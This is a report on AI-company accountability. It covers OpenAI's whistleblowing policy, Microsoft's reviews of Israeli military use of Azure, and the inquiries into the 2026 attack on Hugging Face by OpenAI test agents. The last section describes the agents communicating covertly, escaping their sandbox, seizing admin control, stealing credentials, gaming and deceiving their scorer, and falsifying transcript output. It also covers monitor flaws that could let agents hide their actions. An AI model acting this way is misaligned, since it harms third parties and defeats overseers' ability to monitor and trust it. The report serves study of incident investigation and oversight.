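William Saunders, one of the signatories, defined trade secrets more narrowly in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. For him, they were information about how a system works that another organisation could use to copy it, putting its owner at a competitive disadvantage. He considered internal discussions, and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage, to be confidential but not trade secrets. On this view, an employee could reveal that managers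 had cut a safety test short and still not explain how the model worked.

That answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Test results can legally qualify as trade secrets, and the best proof of a dangerous capability may be the output that demonstrates it. The signatories also did not define when a process had "failed" or say who would decide. A company could insist that its review had worked while an employee believed it had failed and felt free to publish.

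### What OpenAI promises in its 2026 policy

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. The 2024 policy was three pages long and stressed the duty to report misconduct. OpenAI replaced it with the 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which treats AI safety concerns as a separate category.

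The policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to OpenAI. Former employees appear only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires their inclusion. Their omission elsewhere is notable because the earlier dispute was largely about people who had left.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A breach of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policy | A product or model that could harm customers, third parties or society |
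| Where to report | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the anonymous Integrity Line | Preferably colleagues and managers in the normal course of work; Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time |
| Who examines it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security | Compliance, with subject experts |
| Question | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
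| What the reporter hears | Acknowledgement, normally within 2 business days; an update, normally within 30 days; the outcome, within privacy and legal limits | Notice that the review has ended, and the outcome "to the extent appropriate" |

OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a case. In misconduct cases, the investigator gathers documents, interviews those involved, and reports to a manager to agree on the outcome. OpenAI may notify the board's audit committee about a serious case. For some complaints, including those about retaliation, staff may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

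OpenAI says its process for safety concerns is "not considered a formal investigation". Suppose an engineer reports that a model gives too much help with designing weapons, and Compliance finds that the responsible executives saw the test results and approved the release. Compliance could then close the concern, even if the engineer was right about the danger. This approach is defensible, because compliance staff are poorly placed to overrule experts on a technical judgement. They can also escalate a concern to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. But the process offers little to an insider who complains that the leadership understands the risk and has accepted it.

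Some concerns involve both safety and misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks from its models, as an example of a safety concern, and it treats an intentional violation of its AI policies as misconduct. If a team skips a required test, it may take an investigation to find out whether the team did so on purpose.

OpenAI also tells staff that they are always free to report to an outside authority without notifying the company first, whereas the 2024 complaint alleged that they needed its consent. The policy names the SEC, Congress and the California attorney general, among others. It does not extend this freedom to reports to journalists or outside researchers, and it lists leaks to the media as misconduct. That distinction would be central to the company's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026.

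AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision before it received them, so AIWI may not have caused the improvements. Among the remaining gaps, reporters can't appeal an outcome they disagree with, and they have no assurance that the company won't use legal privilege to withhold discussions of a report. OpenAI also did not describe a separate procedure for misconduct by senior leaders.

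### What other developers publish

Anthropic has published a narrower policy than OpenAI's. According to AIWI, it covers noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's own rules for managing the risks of increasingly capable models. This channel would suit an employee who thinks the company skipped a required safeguard, but it is less obviously suited to one who thinks the rules themselves are too weak. OpenAI's definition would cover that concern.

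AIWI reported in January 2026 that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no whistleblowing policy. However, in answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI and Anthropic said they had non-public policies, while the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer. In an earlier round, xAI had told the institute that its policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees, but this means people considering a job there cannot check their protection before they join. Developers may also be legally required to provide reporting channels in California and the EU, whether or not they publish the details.

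### Evidence of how the channels work

Employees may be unable to enforce the promises in a company's published policy. AIWI warns that US employment contracts commonly preserve management's discretion, so an internal promise not to retaliate may add little to existing statutory protection. It recommends that insiders consult an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern.

AIWI also cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most people try company channels first. About three-quarters of those who received SEC whistleblower awards had initially raised the matter inside their organisations. Internal reporters would therefore make up a large share of retaliation cases even if reporting internally were no riskier than going outside. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know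 how many people used each route and suffered no harm.

It would help if OpenAI published similar figures on how many safety concerns reached the board committee, how many changed a decision, and how many of the people who raised them were still employed a year later. AIWI found no commitment in the 2026 policy to report on such activity to the board, employees or the public.

Most of the available evidence comes from disputes. OpenAI introduced the Integrity Line in April 2024 and launched its GPT-4o model in May. In July, according to Grassley, the Washington Post quoted employees who said the company had "squeezed" safety testing to meet the launch date, and reported that the episode had prompted several current and former staff to speak out. It is not publicly known whether any of them tried the Integrity Line first.

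## Microsoft's two reviews of the Israeli military's use of its cloud and AI, 2025

In 2025 Microsoft investigated twice whether the Israeli military was misusing its technology during the war in Gaza. In May it announced that it had found no evidence of misuse. In September, after journalists published a more specific allegation, it cut off some of the services it sold to Israel's defence ministry. These services ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where customers store data and run software, including AI models, in Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft's investigators had a harder job than WilmerHale did when it investigated Altman's dismissal, because much of the information they needed was a military customer's secret, while WilmerHale's client owned most of the relevant records.

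### The employees' protests

Some employees had been objecting to the contracts since at least 2024. That October, Microsoft fired Hossam Nasr, who had helped organise an unauthorised vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Nasr is an organiser with No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees that wants the company to cut its ties to Israel.

In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that AI models from Microsoft and OpenAI had been used in a programme to choose bombing targets. *Microsoft workers say they've been fired after 50th anniversary protest* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Microsoft ejected five employees from a meeting with its chief executive, Satya Nadella, the same month for protesting against its contracts with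 the Israeli military. In April a software engineer, Ibtihal Aboussad, interrupted the company's anniversary event and accused it of selling "AI weapons", and a colleague, Vaniya Agrawal, interrupted a later part of the event. The protest group No Azure for Apartheid said that Microsoft dismissed both within days. Microsoft said it offered employees many ways to be heard but asked them not to disrupt business.

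Microsoft fired another employee in May for interrupting a speech by Nadella, according to OPB's *Microsoft fires employee who interrupted CEO's speech to protest AI tech* (2025). In August protesters camped at the headquarters, and seven people occupied the office of Brad Smith, the company's president. Police arrested all seven, two of whom were employees. Microsoft fired those two and two other employees who had joined the encampments, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company's ties to Israel*. The company cited serious breaches of policy and said the demonstrations had "created significant safety concerns".

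Microsoft said it dismissed these employees for their conduct, not their opinions. Occupying an office is disruptive even if the allegation behind it is true, so the firings don't show that the company was punishing them for raising a concern. The firings may still have discouraged colleagues who knew more from speaking up. Microsoft said the concerns it heard from staff were about media reports. The insiders who later gave journalists internal documents stayed anonymous.

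### The first review

Microsoft announced the result of its first review on 15 May 2025 in an unsigned blog post. It said it had conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm for additional fact-finding (Microsoft, 2025). According to the post, the reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. They found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in the conflict. They also found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms of service or its AI code of conduct.

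In its May statement, Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government cloud systems supplied by other companies. "By definition, our reviews do not cover these situations," it wrote. That was a useful admission, since a finding of no evidence is only as good as the reviewers' access. But Microsoft did not mention until September that, in this type of investigation, it would not read what a customer had stored on Azure itself. A reader of the May statement could easily have assumed that the reviewers could examine everything in Microsoft's own data centres.

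Microsoft did not name the outside firm or publish its report, and would not say whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*). No Azure for Apartheid demanded the full report, and Nasr called the statement a "PR stunt". Cindy Cohn, who led the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed "a little bit of transparency" but said many questions remained.

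### What journalists reported about Unit 8200

On 6 August the Guardian published a joint investigation with +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It concerned Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit comparable to the US National Security Agency. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls into a segregated area of Azure. It had previously kept the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects on its own servers. Israeli sources said the new goal was to store "a million calls an hour".

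The journalists had interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and obtained internal Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The journalists said they could not tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, so the figure is not a count of recorded calls. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

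It was less clear what Microsoft had known. Nadella met the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, at the company's headquarters in late 2021. According to the Guardian, the unit told Microsoft that it planned to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. The documents apparently did not state the purpose. One intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had received clearer hints and could easily have inferred it, because they knew that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio.

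Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes and that the company's work with the unit was about cybersecurity. It said it had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians through its services. The Israeli military said Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data, a statement hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found the following month.

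### The second review and the September cut-off

Microsoft announced a second review on 15 August. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm, to examine the Guardian's allegation that a military unit was using Azure to store calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The company said its standard terms prohibited this use and promised to publish the factual findings.

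The investigators worked from Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith told employees on 25 September, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that they did not open the ministry's files. An invoice can show how much storage a customer bought and in which country, and an email can show what an engineer believed the storage was for, but neither can confirm that a particular file is an intercepted phone call.

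Smith wrote that the review had found "evidence that supports elements of The Guardian's reporting". The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not name the unit that had lost access or say which elements of the reporting the evidence did not support.

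SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an AP report, described this as evidence that the customer had violated the terms of service. In his memo, Smith said that Microsoft was taking steps to ensure compliance, but he did not say that the ministry had breached its contract. In the US Department of Energy's terms, the concern was partially substantiated.

The practical effect may have been small. The Israeli military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell the AP how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance work to one of them. An anonymous Israeli security official said Microsoft's action would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the armed forces. Microsoft later cited reports that the ministry planned to transfer the data to a competitor's cloud.

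### Why the answer changed

Microsoft's explanation is that it received better information. In August it said that the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". In September Smith thanked the newspaper and said that its sources outside Microsoft had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". This explanation is partly persuasive, because an investigator looking for a large audio archive in the Netherlands knows which invoices and mailboxes to search.

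However, the evidence that Smith described came from Microsoft's own business records, which the first reviewers could presumably have searched too. The documents leaked to the Guardian were also Microsoft's. Before the first review ended, the AP had already reported that internal Microsoft data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, and that the military was using Azure to process intercepted calls and text messages. The first reviewers therefore had a strong lead, though not the storage figures that the Guardian later published.

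Microsoft may also have pursued the wrong question in its first review. In May it emphasised the question of whether its technology had helped to target or harm people. To prove such harm, an investigator would have to trace a recording from Azure through military analysts to an airstrike, mostly in systems that Microsoft cannot see. The second review covered the storage of calls, which leaves traces in Microsoft's accounts. The two results could both be correct, since Microsoft has never said that it found evidence of harm.

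That explanation doesn't account for the other finding in May, of no evidence that the terms of service had been breached. If those terms already prohibited mass surveillance, as Microsoft said in August, a proper check for breaches should have covered it. In May the company had described the terms as banning harm and unlawful effects on people, and didn't mention surveillance. The reviewers may have looked mainly for harm, and Microsoft may then have announced a broader conclusion than their work supported.

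The choice of witnesses probably mattered too. According to Arab News, the Guardian reported that the May finding was based on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel, and that senior executives now doubted what those staff had told them. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had said online that they had served in it or were reservists. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, concludes that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least".

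The claim about the assurances comes from anonymous sources, and past military service doesn't prove that anyone concealed anything. But the claim is consistent with how Microsoft described the two reviews. Microsoft highlighted interviews in the first and financial records and messages in the second, and an employee can leave something out of an interview more easily than out of three years of emails.

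Outside reporting was therefore probably decisive, more because it gave Microsoft a question it could answer from its own records than because it supplied secret evidence. It also gave executives in the United States a reason to stop relying on colleagues in Israel.

### Departures and the final report in 2026

Microsoft continued to examine its Israeli subsidiary. In May 2026 the subsidiary announced that its general manager, Alon Haimovich, was leaving. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* linked his departure to global management's investigation into the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry. The Jerusalem Post reported that several managers in the subsidiary's governance department had also left, and described a claim that local management had not been fully transparent about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems.

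Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* similarly reported that a team from abroad had examined how reliably the Israeli branch reported to headquarters. Microsoft declined to comment on that report. Globes wrote that Microsoft France would manage the branch for the time being, but company sources denied this to Ynet.

The National (2026) reported that Microsoft closed the inquiry in early June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* said that Covington had finished its work and that the factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but did not say whether the ministry had offered evidence. The summary is in Microsoft's own words, and the company did not release a report by Covington.

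The Decoder noted that nobody had examined the contents of the military data and that Microsoft did not mention the staff departures. The summary also contains no finding about who at the company knew what the storage was for. Microsoft promised five changes:

- stronger checks before it signs national security contracts
- a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States
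- periodic reviews of its policies on acceptable use and national security work
- more guidance for employees on what customers may do with its products
- an additional way for employees to raise concerns about how the company develops or deploys technology.

The review of clearances may be the most relevant to why the first review failed. Microsoft did not explain what had gone wrong, but a clearance can forbid an employee to tell headquarters what a government customer is doing. To solve that problem, Microsoft would have to agree with the customer in advance on what its staff may report, rather than conduct better interviews.

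The new reporting channel, Trusted Technology Review, has been open since autumn 2025 and accepts anonymous reports from any employee who believes a practice violates company policy. Microsoft says its ban on retaliation applies. The channel would suit an engineer who suspects that a customer is storing intercepted calls, but many of the protesters want the company to stop selling to the Israeli military altogether.

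Microsoft presents the outcome as principled enforcement of its terms that also protected customers' privacy, while the protesters credit public pressure. Nasr called the September decision a "significant and unprecedented win", but said Microsoft had disabled only a small subset of services for one unit and kept most of the contract. Truthout's *Microsoft Ousts Head of Israeli Branch Over Use of Tech* reports that when Haimovich left, No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of making him a scapegoat and said he had worked closely with Nadella. Microsoft had earlier rejected any suggestion that its leadership supported the surveillance project. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter.

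The timing partly supports the protesters' account. Employees had complained for months before the first review, but Microsoft disabled the services only after the Guardian's report, and about a month after the August protests at its headquarters. Pressure from staff may have helped bring about both reviews, while the leaked documents made it harder for Microsoft to close the second one without acting.

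In October 2025 Human Rights Watch (2025) and other rights groups published a letter urging Microsoft to suspend any business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. In August 2026 the protest organisers were still calling for a complete break, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

Some shareholders want Microsoft to report on whether its human rights checks work, including whether they catch misuse by military customers. Their proposal failed in December 2025 with just over 26% of the vote. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), shareholders have refiled it for a vote on 8 December 2026, and its backers now hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, up from $80 million the year before.

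## The inquiries into the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, and it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Nobody told the agents to attack anyone. They were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

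Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents four days later and announced this on 21 July, in a post it later updated with news of its outside investigators (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026). Both companies accepted that the attack had happened, but it was harder for outsiders to learn why the agents did it, whether anyone had warned OpenAI, and how far to trust OpenAI's explanation.

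### The employees' warning

On 29 September, a month after the main reports on the attack, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* described emails two OpenAI employees had sent to top executives months before the attack. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for OpenAI to release the models on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

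The public account of this exchange comes from that one article. The reporters saw the messages, which makes the story stronger than one based on recollection. But the newspaper paraphrased the emails, gave no exact dates and did not name the executives who replied, so readers can't tell which tests the employees meant. The newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed. House Democrats later repeated the story in a letter to OpenAI, but *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) makes clear that they cited the newspaper and added no separate confirmation.

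OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told The New York Times that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security. He did not deny the exchange in his reported answer.

Other insiders had already described weak monitoring. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI’s loss of control*, four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default, and that the tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. These sources were also anonymous, and some of them may have spoken to The New York Times as well.

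The employees are not reported to have predicted that agents would attack another company. They were worried about whether staff would notice if a test went wrong. OpenAI gave a timeline in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that bears on exactly this:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
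- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were again using a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service. They took it offline and closed the weaknesses they knew about.
- On 7 July the tests resumed, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face found a new way to communicate the next day.
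- On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to the attack, which had ended six days earlier.

Responders had therefore identified a message board ten days before the tests resumed. Yet OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board, or the significance of the agents' communication, when the company dealt with the July outage. It conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Better monitoring would have helped, but some of the monitoring had worked. The people who saw the results either didn't recognise the danger or didn't get a warning to someone who would stop the tests.

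No published inquiry is known to have examined the employees' emails. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour, but they finished a month before the story appeared, and their agreed questions excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response. A separate report by a group of engineers and researchers, released on 25 September, described more of what the agents had done, including attempts to message Anthropic's model Claude. OpenAI limited its own report to technical lessons and said it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. That review could establish who received the emails and what they did about them, if OpenAI includes those questions.

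### The August reports compared

The joint report by METR and Redwood was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own report was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The table compares how the two inquiries worked.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions | OpenAI | The two sides agreed on seven questions; OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July |
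| Logs | OpenAI's own systems, plus transcripts of past training and tests | About 1.2 million message-board entries and 1,300 transcripts, all supplied by OpenAI |
| Staff | Teams across the company, helped by outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike | Nine OpenAI researchers |
| Time | 37 days from linking its agents to the attack until publication | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August |
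| Who could redact | OpenAI | OpenAI, apart from the high-level scope and terms |
| Main findings | Training had rewarded cheating and unauthorised communication; some early signals could have prompted a faster response | About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack |
| Left open | How well its process for handling such incidents worked, which it was still reviewing | Whether agents had altered some records without leaving a trace, and whether the AI used for the analysis had misled the investigators |

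The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the misbehaviour. The first six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was fair because many of the test's tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and an agent stuck on one has a strong reason to look for a way to cheat.

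The agreement left out three other topics that METR had proposed: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. These would probably matter more than the order of events on 11 July to someone deciding whether the models were safe to use.

OpenAI addressed the training question itself. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model's attempts at tasks when they score well, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did. OpenAI described an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but found a way to reach it, copied it and earned the reward. OpenAI's staff searched old transcripts and found that this kind of cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the attack. The explanation is plausible and doesn't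 flatter OpenAI, but METR and Redwood could not check it under their terms.

### Where the two reports disagree

OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, and Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion in its own reconstruction. Wijk and colleagues, the METR and Redwood investigators, concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

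To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into the target program. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking in. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way, though OpenAI had not set up such a check. They went to Hugging Face hoping to learn more about the scorer from records of other test runs.

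This difference affects what OpenAI should fix. If the agents were trying to get the answers, OpenAI could start by storing them more securely. If the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were trying to deceive whoever was marking the test, better storage would do little, and OpenAI would need to address how its models treat any system that judges them. OpenAI separately reported that agents had tried to deceive the scorer, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis.

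The reports also seem to conflict on whether the agents falsified records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified actions in at least 96 transcripts that OpenAI had given them. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The claims could both be true if OpenAI meant that no agent had changed a log after the system wrote it, since the agents had interfered one step earlier and the system accurately recorded a false result. The outside investigators had no chance to respond to OpenAI's claim in their own report, so readers have to work this out for themselves.

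### How the outside investigators tested their evidence

OpenAI had planned for METR and Redwood to spend two days on site. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search was likely to miss agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. The investigators asked how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts and noted in their drafts that the set might be incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back twice, and for the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts picked by a simple search for use of the message board.

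To check this larger set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This is a good way to test whether a company has held back evidence when investigators can't see everything it has. But OpenAI had also supplied the messages, so the check would miss an agent absent from both collections.

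The investigators also used the extra visits to correct misunderstandings. On the third, they learned that "PHASEONE", a term used throughout the message board, was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a change to Hugging Face's code, but didn't make clear that this was malicious or deceptive.

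Wijk and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, although they noticed no specific case. They said that without AI help, an inquiry like this would have been impossible in the time they had. Using another developer's model might have avoided the conflict of interest, but it would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

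The investigators took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. They also disclosed that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident. They said these concerns had influenced judgement calls in the drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. Few hired investigators admit to such influence, and it is a reason to give more weight to the facts they reported than to their praise for OpenAI's cooperation.

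### The dispute over METR's access

OpenAI staff disagreed about how much METR should see. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outside groups could not view the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, said he had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team working with METR. It later dismissed him after a leak investigation.

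OpenAI had secrets to protect. A competitor that learned how OpenAI designs its models could save months of research, and outside researchers can't forget a design they have seen. Evaluators such as METR work with several developers at once. The transcripts carry some of this risk because they contain the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI let the investigators read this reasoning in full but limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts in the public report, so they had to paraphrase others. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than a hundred verbatim excerpts.

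Korbak's worry also proved partly right. METR's investigators got only part of the access that METR considers necessary for a thorough inquiry. They received nearly complete transcripts and interviewed staff, but they could not search the training data or run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to that model as well. It also removed from the joint report some information about how it had trained and used the model.

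The investigators said OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. This may be true of the questions they were allowed to answer, but those questions did not include what caused the behaviour. Details of the model's training might have helped to explain that.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's argument that a narrower first inquiry can be worthwhile because it gives the public basic facts sooner. This inquiry did so about six weeks after the attack. A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* was less satisfied and blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested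 that legislation could require this for serious incidents.

How much an evaluator needs to know about a model's design depends on the question. The transcripts were enough to establish that about 700 agents joined the attack, because the agents wrote down so much of their reasoning. Transcripts would be less useful for a model that did more of its reasoning without writing it down. An evaluator who did not know that the design allowed this could read every transcript and still overestimate how much of the reasoning they had seen. Before OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, they had raised concerns inside the company about designs of this kind.

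### Evaluators inside the companies

After the attack, AI companies began to promise outside researchers more regular access. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices or systems for a period, rather than asking a few questions after an accident. On 12 September, Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

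On 29 September OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the US administration. One of its four commitments was to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Koch and his co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, objected that under a voluntary system a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". A company could honour the commitment to work with an evaluator and still give it very little access, because the two sides negotiate access afterwards.

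In October Anthropic announced more generous terms than METR had received in the Hugging Face inquiry. METR staff would get "employee-like access" to Anthropic's hardware, offices, internal tools and systems. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic told employees to share information with them, except in categories it excluded because of the high risk of leaks, including the designs of its models ("model architectures").

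This is a large improvement for most purposes. An evaluator who works alongside staff can notice a problem that nobody thought to put in an agreement and ask an engineer about it the same day. The exception for architectures could still matter a good deal, because an evaluator would need the excluded information to judge whether a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. An employee with that concern would also need to know whether explaining it to METR broke the rules. Korbak has called for clear rules on how staff may interact with auditors.

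OpenAI had already run its own pilot, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring system. It ran from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the Hugging Face inquiry. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises.

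The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Another might have let agents built on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, bypass security restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards in its products, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

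The pilot has come closer than any other outside inquiry to addressing the two employees' complaint. It assessed the monitoring system in use on and before 21 July, soon after the attack, and found serious weaknesses. It did not examine whether executives had received warnings about monitoring, and a flaw that agents could exploit is different from a decision not to monitor a test at all. The findings still make the employees' concern more credible.

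The public learned less from the pilot than from the Hugging Face inquiry, even though the researchers went deeper into OpenAI's systems in the pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and METR said that the company did so. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. Their report on the attack had opened by stating whether OpenAI had removed anything important, but they couldn't give readers the same independent assurance about the pilot.

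METR and Redwood said they had not designed the pilot to give the public full transparency and expected future evaluations to be more open, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relayed a CNBC report. Some secrecy was justified, because a detailed account of how to escape monitoring could help someone do it. A hypothetical statement such as "OpenAI removed two findings about unrepaired flaws" would carry much less of that risk, and readers would know that the summary was incomplete.

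### OpenAI's replay test

According to Constantin, OpenAI said at the end of October that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the attack. In a replay, staff run a new monitoring system over the records of a past incident to see when it would have raised an alarm.

OpenAI had done related tests for its August report. It found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it tried. In another experiment, giving models the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial products could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure outside their task to less than 1% of its original level. OpenAI called these results preliminary. They suggest that its existing safeguards would have reduced the danger in the July tests if it had used them.

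A successful replay shows that the records contained warning signs that software could detect. This is worth testing because the agents might have hidden their plans too well for any monitor to find. A success also weakens the argument that OpenAI could not have foreseen the attack, and it supports the employees who had asked for better monitoring.

Testing the monitors on the same attack can't show how well they will handle the next incident. By October OpenAI knew which agents had attacked, how they had communicated and what they had tried to do. Engineers who build a monitor with that knowledge will probably catch the same attack. A harder test would use an incident the engineers had never seen, or have an independent evaluator try to get agents past the monitors.

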